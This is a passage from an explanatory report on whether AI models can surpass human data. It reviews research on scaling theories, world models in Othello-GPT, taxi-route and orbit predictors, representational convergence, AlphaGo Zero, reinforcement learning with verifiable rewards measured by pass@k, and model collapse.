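Unlike the chess experiment, this one doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because developers also train commercial models with RL. The AI could have won without a detailed model of each listener, by offering so many arguments that one was likely to appeal, although the data can't confirm that this is why the number of claims mattered. When limited to human speed and length, it was about as persuasive as coached champion debaters. That is what you would expect if human data had brought it to about the level of the best people and its speed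 explained the rest of its advantage. But matching one group once, under limits the model wasn't designed for, is weak evidence of a ceiling.

### Where a better model of people would help

There is little sign so far that modeling people imperfectly has held AI back on tasks where success doesn't depend on human opinion. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any person, though it predicts human moves poorly. Predicting people better also seems to add little general ability. Centaur, a version of Llama with extra training on laboratory tasks, became much better than Llama at predicting participants' choices, but it improved on only some general tests of ability and stayed about level overall. This is a limited test, because the extra training covered a narrow set of tasks and added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original model.

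Accurate prediction matters, since a model that predicts chemistry papers better will usually know more chemistry. But predicting which of two authors would have written "furthermore" matters much less for a chemist's purposes. A simplified model of people limits capability only to the extent that it leaves out something the task needs.

Teaching may need a good deal of knowledge about the individual pupil. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54, the right help depends on whether the mistake was a slip or a habit. A tutor that knows only what most pupils get wrong will often give the wrong explanation. Managing a team, negotiating with a particular opponent and helping a patient keep to a treatment are similar, because the average person's reaction is a poor guide to how a particular person will react.

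Feedback can often make up for a weak model. A charity unsure which of two letters will raise more money can send each to 1,000 people and count the donations. A tutor can ask the pupil to explain the answer. A good model matters most where trying things out is slow or dangerous. For example, a government can't hold several practice evacuations during a flood to see who refuses to leave the city.

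For AGI, the relevant standard is how well another person could predict someone's answers. The interview and digital-twin studies instead compared simulations with people's own answers, which a spouse or an old colleague would also often get wrong. A system could therefore predict individuals quite badly and still do no worse than most people.

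## Whether larger models learn richer structure

Loss alone can't show whether a larger model has learned more of the structure underlying the text. Researchers have therefore tried to explain why loss falls as models grow, and have tested trained models for that structure. The results so far suggest that the kind of data matters at least as much as model size.

### Why loss falls smoothly

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model learns a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as how to continue a numbered list. In this account, the model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first, meaning those it needs most often to predict text.

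Suppose that the kth most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly on every token that needs a later one, so its excess loss is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as 1/N^α, the same form as the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula. The curve looks smooth because it averages over many small, sudden gains.

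Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 tasks, some of which appear far more often than others. In each task, a network must determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros add up to an odd number. Small networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia family of open models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Predictions for some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved over several sizes. This could mean that predicting a typical token draws on many skills, or that learning is gradual. The researchers say their assumption that skills are separate is probably their riskiest.

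Later work keeps the idea of skills but questions the order in which models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network finishes one skill before it makes progress on the next. The model predicts that loss falls at the same rate with more training steps as with more parameters. This seems closer to published scaling laws, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes recent experiments in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. In other experiments, splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed sudden gains hidden by the average.

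*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the smooth curve by the fact that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space, and the model's width is the number of dimensions in that space. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another. A model a few thousand dimensions wide has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so it must either drop most of them or let their directions overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition. When directions overlap, activating one concept slightly activates others, and this interference makes predictions worse.

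The average squared overlap between directions in a space of width m is about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss from interference. Liu and colleagues found that in four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. But doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters in the Chinchilla models.

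*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the supporting measurements come from the output head, the last part of the network, which turns its internal state into a probability for each token. Those measurements don't show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also expect a different pattern above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper instead of wider.

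### What the theories imply for rare knowledge

These explanations imply different things about important knowledge that seldom comes up, such as how to recognize a rare disease. If Michaud and colleagues are right, a small model lacks it completely. With the exponent they measured for Pythia, 0.083, a skill a thousand times rarer than another comes about 590 times further down the list. A model would need about 590 times as many parameters and about 1,000 times as many training steps to learn it.

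If Liu and colleagues are right, the model represents the concept early but imprecisely. In their simulations, common features had directions nearly at right angles to one another, while rare ones overlapped more. A model might therefore represent the disease but fail to distinguish it reliably from similar ones, and each increase in width would make such errors a little less likely. Both theories could be partly right, because a model needs concepts as well as the skills to use them. Liu and colleagues suggest splitting the loss into a part from representing concepts and a part from processing them.

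Neither theory covers whether a skill matches the true structure of the world. In the earlier example of the bat farmer's disease, "patients from this clinic usually develop a fever" could count as a skill, and so could the true rule about incubation. To find out which kind a model has learned, researchers need cases where they already know the true structure.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

One such case is the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colors of many discs, which may have changed several times.

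Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, on lists of Othello moves, such as "F4", without giving it the board or the rules. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. To check that it hadn't memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

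They then used a probe to look for the board inside the model. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts a fact from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes along the way). Here, it predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They adjusted the activations partway through the computation until the probe decoded one disc as the opposite color, then ran the rest of the computation. If the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves, its predictions should match the altered board. They did, averaging 0.12 errors per position against the altered board's legal moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally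 well on boards that no legal game could produce.

Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, however, got more than 20% of squares wrong when they classified discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT, which predicts the moves of both players, instead represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. With these labels, linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) classified about 99.5% of squares correctly in the later layers.

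*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes later studies as showing that the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven kinds of language model, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and describes its results as more direct evidence that such models can learn the board.

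These results show that predicting sequences can teach a model more than which tokens tend to go together. But Othello has 64 squares and a few exact rules, and the researchers could generate as many games as they liked. Probing a language model for the true state of the world behind a newspaper article is much harder, because nobody can list that state.

### Whether models converge on the same picture of the world

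Another approach is to compare models with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models improve, they converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from text or pictures. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of ideal forms.

Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had not been trained on images. To measure agreement, they took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, a vision model found the ten other images it represented most similarly. A language model did the same with the captions. The score is the share of the ten neighbors that both models found, which would be about 1% by chance. One typical pair of models scored 13.5%.

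They found only a very weak trend with another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of all the items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that much of the reported convergence in overall arrangement came from how it was measured. Wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Correcting for both effects removed most of the convergence in overall arrangement, but the agreement about neighbors remained. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors without agreeing on the distances between them.

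Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that shared neighbors show much either. With only 1,024 items, a photo of a car and its caption may both have other cars as neighbors because nothing closer is available. Raising the number of items to 15 million cut the vision and language models' agreement on the ten nearest neighbors from 13.5% to 0.8%. The vision model could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption naming the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbors.

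When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of all items as neighbors, agreement between text and images stayed about the same as the set grew. Models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to roughly 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued in 55 language models. It had not continued on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, where the newest models scored much higher without agreeing more with the vision model. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. They tested only one family of vision models, so improving both kinds of model together might still increase agreement.

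*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) disputes both criticisms. It reports that correcting for the choice of the best-matching layers can itself remove the overall trend. It also attributes at least part of the collapse on larger sets to ten neighbors covering a shorter distance when the set is denser. On this account, overall convergence is still an open question.

Whether text and images eventually lead to the same representation affects LeCun's argument about what text leaves out. If they did, a model trained on text alone would lose little by not training on images. Current evidence supports a shared representation for broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but gives little reason to expect one for fine visual detail.

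Complete agreement wouldn't prove that the models were right, either. Models that learn from overlapping parts of the internet could converge on human categories, including mistaken ones, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what they converge to. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, also objects that different causes can produce identical observations, so a representation that captures only the observations isn't enough to predict what an intervention would do. For example, barometers fall before storms, but observing this many times doesn't tell you whether holding the needle up would keep the weather fine. The objection is correct, but it applies less strongly to human text than to raw measurements, because people also write down what happened when they intervened.

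### Directions without a map

The route planner in the first section, whose map had nonexistent bridges, resembles a real experiment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi trips in Manhattan into sequences of directions, such as "east" and "north", and trained models to predict the next direction. Some models learned from the shortest route for each trip, others from shortest routes calculated with simulated changes in traffic, and others from random walks through the streets.

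The models did very well on the usual measures. Almost 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. A probe could identify the current intersection from the models' activations more than 90% of the time.

But making legal moves can be a weak test of whether a model tracks the board. Suppose Connect Four had columns 1,000 rows tall and players kept dropping discs until the board was full. A program that picked a column at random, without seeing the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test has to look much further ahead than the next move.

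Vafa and colleagues did this for the streets. If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. It should also distinguish between routes that have led to different places. The researchers scored both abilities from 0 to 1. They then added detours, which sometimes replaced the model's next turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, but always left a way to reach the destination.

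| Training routes | Parameters | Training tokens | Treating equivalent routes alike | Telling places apart | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 66% |
| Varied shortest | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's trips were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips failed. The model's training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so about a third of trips would include a detour at that rate. This suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one detour.

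When the researchers drew maps from the models' routes, the maps included flyovers and streets that ran in physically impossible directions. Occasional errors don't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the random-walk model's rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well, but the one trained on real championship games failed in most cases to recognize that different openings led to the same board. It also failed immediately when the researchers forced it to play unexpected moves.

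### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets precisely, and Newton later explained them with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

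They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In one test, the researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In another, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. It found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

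Part of this failure may be harmless. The path of a light planet around its sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so Earth would follow almost the same orbit if it were twice as heavy. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, which could have revealed their masses. A model can therefore predict these orbits almost as well without knowing a planet's mass, and it has almost no way to learn the mass from a list of positions. But the force depends on that mass, so a fairer test would have the model predict the planet's acceleration, which depends only on the sun's mass and distance.

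The missing mass doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance altogether, since the model had access to each planet's distance from its sun. For any planet, gravity is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. A model that had learned this rule could apply it to comets and spacecraft, but a model that uses a separate rule of thumb for each kind of orbit has to learn each new kind from scratch.

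A simplification is useful if it keeps the variables that matter for the task. A subway map distorts distances but correctly shows which stations connect, so it is good for choosing trains but poor for deciding whether to walk. Kepler's ellipses predict where Mars will be next year without including force, but they can't predict what would happen if another star passed close to the Sun.

Vafa and colleagues found a simplification of this kind in Othello. When they trained a model further to report the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the right ones. The model had recovered "enough of" the board to choose the next move, but not enough to answer questions like which player has more discs. Models that scored worse on the researchers' measures also learned to answer such questions less well.

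This result is consistent with the probes that found almost the whole board inside Othello-GPT, because a model can have accurate information and still fail to apply it to an unfamiliar task. Probes show that the activations contain the board, and interventions show that the model uses it to predict moves. The 2025 study tested whether the model also relies on the board when it learns something new from a few examples.

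The network's design may be part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues note that in earlier work, a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, so orbital data can be enough for a learner with the right starting assumptions. They also tested five designs on the simple task of tracking a position along a line. Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, consistently did worse than the other four.

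### Good output from badly organized knowledge

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard training can leave a network badly organized internally even when its output is almost perfect. They call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network learns one idea several times in unconnected pieces. For example, a model might learn to add apples and to add dollars as two unrelated skills. It is entangled if ideas that should be separate interfere with each other.

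Researchers compared tiny networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures should "breed" over many generations. Others were trained in the standard way to reproduce the finished pictures. The results looked nearly identical, but in the evolved skull network a single connection could control a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open. Changing connections in the trained network tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways.

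Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ. Thomas discusses it alongside catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Both points matter for capability, because a badly organized model could do well on familiar tests and still be hard to improve.

The experiment is only weak evidence about large language models. A network trained to draw a single skull gains little from learning that faces usually have two matching eyes, because storing each eye separately works just as well. A language model trained on millions of descriptions of faces would save much more capacity by learning the general rule.

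### What changes with size

The scaling view predicts that larger models will have more coherent maps. The taxi study tests this only roughly, because the researchers trained two sizes of model on each set of routes but analyzed only the one that predicted better. Still, the model trained on varied shortest routes had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route model and 14 times as much data, but its map was no more coherent overall. The random-walk model was the same size as the varied-route model and had less than three times as much data, yet its map was far more coherent.

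This is probably because random walks include streets that no efficient driver would use. Championship Othello games have a similar gap because experts avoid most legal moves, though the model trained on them also had far fewer games to learn from.

Much human writing, like the efficient taxi routes, leaves out mistakes and how to recover from them. Mathematicians usually publish the proof that worked without the failed attempts, and a recipe rarely explains how to rescue a sauce if you add the eggs too early. These gaps could leave a model with an inaccurate picture of the subject even if it predicts the text very well. But human data as a whole is more varied than taxi routes, and cooking forums probably include questions about how to rescue the sauce.

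The taxi study also tested large language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 for treating equivalent cases alike. On the same measure, Llama 3 scored 0.18 with 8 billion parameters and 0.25 with 70 billion, while Qwen 1.5 scored 0.21 with 72 billion and 0.53 with 110 billion. The larger Llama 3 was also much better at telling different cases apart, but the larger Qwen 1.5 was slightly worse. Size seems to help, but unevenly, and all these models are at least two years old.

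The purpose-built taxi and orbit models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, while Xiaomi's larger model has nearly 700 times as many. Neither study trained increasingly large models on the same data, which would show whether a bad picture of the world eventually becomes a good one. The results show that a model can predict familiar data nearly perfectly and still have a badly wrong picture of the world, but they don't establish a ceiling for current systems.

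Developers don't have to rely on larger models to fix the problem of mistakes missing from human data. A model that acts for itself will make plenty of its own, and in reinforcement learning it can learn what they lead to.

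## Whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond human data

A program that never saw a human game of Go learned to play it better than any human through reinforcement learning. Language models now go through a related kind of training, but only after learning from trillions of words of human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives these models new abilities or mostly makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

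### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The original AlphaGo was trained on human games and then on games against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random and used no human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

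AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating a loop of search, self-play and retraining. At each position, a neural network gave every possible move a probability, p, and estimated the result of the game, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then read ahead, mostly along the moves that the network favored. Reading ahead usually led to better choices than the network's first impression, and it produced a revised set of probabilities, π. The program played both sides in this way until the game ended, and recorded the result as z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

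(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term is the error in the network's estimate of the result. The second, summed over all possible moves a, is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use in pretraining. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The network was therefore still learning by imitation, but it imitated a player that was slightly better than itself because that player could read ahead. If the network gave a move a probability of 5%, but reading ahead showed that the move would capture a large group of stones, the search might raise the probability to 80%. Training would then push the network's own probability from 5% toward 80%. The next search would start from better estimates and could find even better moves.

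Within a day of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating the network that DeepMind had trained on human games, even though that network was better at predicting professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, which are long zigzag sequences of forced moves, but the program mastered them only late in training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. People had tuned earlier programs so closely to chess that adapting them to anything else took a lot of work. The new program, AlphaZero, used the same algorithm for every game and needed only each game's rules.

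Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can apply the rules perfectly, so it can look ahead without trying anything in the real world. It can also determine the winner by counting, and the count is just as reliable when both players are better than any human judge. Games require only computation, so AlphaGo Zero could play about 4.9 million of them in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Because AlphaGo Zero always played against itself, its opponent was never too strong or too weak to learn from.

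### How the method changes for language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check on the final answer takes the place of the winner in Go. With a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, writing out its reasoning each time. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

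advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The reward does not indicate which step of a failed attempt contained the mistake.

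If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model most needs a new approach on these problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests why RL might achieve less with language than with Go. A Go player has at most 361 places for a stone. A language model typically chooses from more than 100,000 tokens, and may choose thousands of times before the program checks its answer. A model that started with random text would practically never earn a reward, so RLVR has to start from a pretrained model. But pretraining also steers the model toward familiar approaches. Attempts that stray far from them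 are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so the model may only ever practice approaches it already partly knows.

Standard RLVR also lacks AlphaGo Zero's search step, which gave the network better moves to learn from than those it proposed on its own. RLVR only selects among attempts that the model already makes.

### How many attempts a model gets

To find out whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems, researchers give it many attempts at each problem, before and after training. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of being right, then

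pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p = 0.01, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If p = 0.000001, that chance is only about 0.03%. Using a large number of attempts, k, therefore separates problems that a model can sometimes solve from those it practically never solves.

Training can improve a model's first attempts while lowering its pass@k at large k. For example, a base model with a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of two test problems will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. If training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

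Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models trained with RLVR did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. (For programming and visual problems, the "base" models had already received some training to follow instructions.) On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the base version of one 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at k = 128.

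The table covers one training run of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested on 821 competition problems that were not used in training.

| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In one group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. They conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve.

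Distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, gave a different result. The distilled model did better than its base model at every k. This shows that a small model can learn new methods, but not how the stronger model acquired them.

### The objection that base models are guessing

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer, so pass@k can reward luck when k is large. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution to five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the RL-trained model. Guessing doesn't explain most of these successes, though six problems is a very small sample.

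Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts.

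The base model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers.

The trained model did not outperform the base model on every set of problems. On two easier sets, the base model found correct solutions within a few attempts, so training had little left to improve. Training also brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and Minerva, which includes many physics problems with answers in other forms.

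There were far too many solutions for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used an AI model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The judge could still make mistakes, and it might favor solutions that spell out every step, a style that RL training may encourage.

They also proved that rewarding right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In large groups, the average advantages are

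correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favors correct reasoning. But if c is zero, there is no correct reasoning to favor. The proof therefore explains how a model comes to reason correctly more often, but not how it finds its first correct solution to a problem.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

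The training run in the table above lasted only 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer, using about 16,000 GPU hours and 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. RL often includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model, which keeps training stable but also limits how much the model can change. The NVIDIA team periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model so that the model could keep moving further from its starting point.

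Pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't settle the dispute, because both sides expect RLVR to improve first attempts. The model had also learned from a stronger model's reasoning before the RL began. Wen and colleagues cite two related studies from 2025 that did measure pass@k. In one, prolonged RL produced new reasoning patterns but some loss in pass@k. In the other, RL produced statistically significant gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts.

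Cai and colleagues tried to use problems from which a model normally learns nothing. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its ability. A stronger teacher model then wrote solutions to 10 problems that the model could barely solve and 10 that it had narrowly failed to solve. They trained the model on these 20 solutions, then used RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

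Across five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, the new training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed on 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others they had solved before.

These figures are good evidence that training can move the boundary measured by pass@256, but RL alone didn't move it. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of choosing better problems. Ordinary RLVR also did better in some cases. For example, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did.

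One starting score is also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 0% on its first attempt at the 2024 AIME and 16.7% with 256 attempts. DeepSeek, its developer, had reported about 86% on the same exam. Perhaps the test cut off the model's long answers or failed to parse them. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the space allowed.

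### When an improvement counts as new

A model can become able to solve a problem without learning any new step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all of them right is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that RLVR overcomes it by improving abilities that the model already has.

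The model has gone beyond its base by the standard of pass@256, but the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem too with ten million attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a trained model has gone beyond its base therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

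The claim that an ability was already in the base model becomes meaningless if any nonzero chance of producing the right output counts as having the ability. A player who chooses Go moves at random could, in principle, reproduce all of AlphaGo Zero's moves in a game, but that wouldn't mean the player already knew how to play Go. If AlphaGo Zero plays 100 moves and has about 200 options each time, the chance of matching them all is about 1 in 10²³⁰.

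The cost of finding a correct solution is a more useful guide. If each attempt costs one cent, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance costs $10,000 on average, while one with a 12% chance costs about eight cents. Whoever pays for the million attempts also needs a way to identify the correct one. Greater reliability could also let a model outperform people without learning any new concepts. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a 1,000-step argument without error 37% of the time, and few people could do that even if they understood every step.

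Total scores can hide such gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the losses increasingly canceled the gains. Training only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. A model that fails eight times may still be able to solve the problem. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

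*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a set of controlled experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, helps explain why the studies disagree. The experiments used artificial reasoning tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were difficult but not out of reach. If a base model can already solve nearly every problem on a standard test when given 256 attempts at each, the test has little room to show a gain, and training on easy problems does little to improve the model.

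The losses matter most for systems that make many attempts and check them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally, and RLVR may make the model unable to solve those same problems. The paper proposes a way to protect this ability during training, but that only preserves what the base model could do. Going further, the paper says, requires something else, such as search, tools or a suitable curriculum.

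### Training on a model's own output

Developers can also add a model's output to the next model's training data. They have a strong reason to try, because models are growing faster than the supply of new human text. However, training on unchecked output can make models worse.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The researchers called this degeneration model collapse.

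When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain plant, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. In that case, the next model never learns about the plant and can't write about it for the model after that. Mistakes also accumulate, because each model learns the previous one's errors along with its accurate statements.

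Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided model collapse if developers kept the original human data and added the generated text to it. Genewein and colleagues suggest also using extra computation to improve a model's output before training on it. The next model would then learn to produce directly what the previous one could produce only with long reasoning or search, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its search.

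Checking the output also helps, but the check has to be very accurate when the problems are hard. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, about 98% of the accepted answers will be right. If it is right only 0.1% of the time, the same checker will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Training on those accepted answers would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

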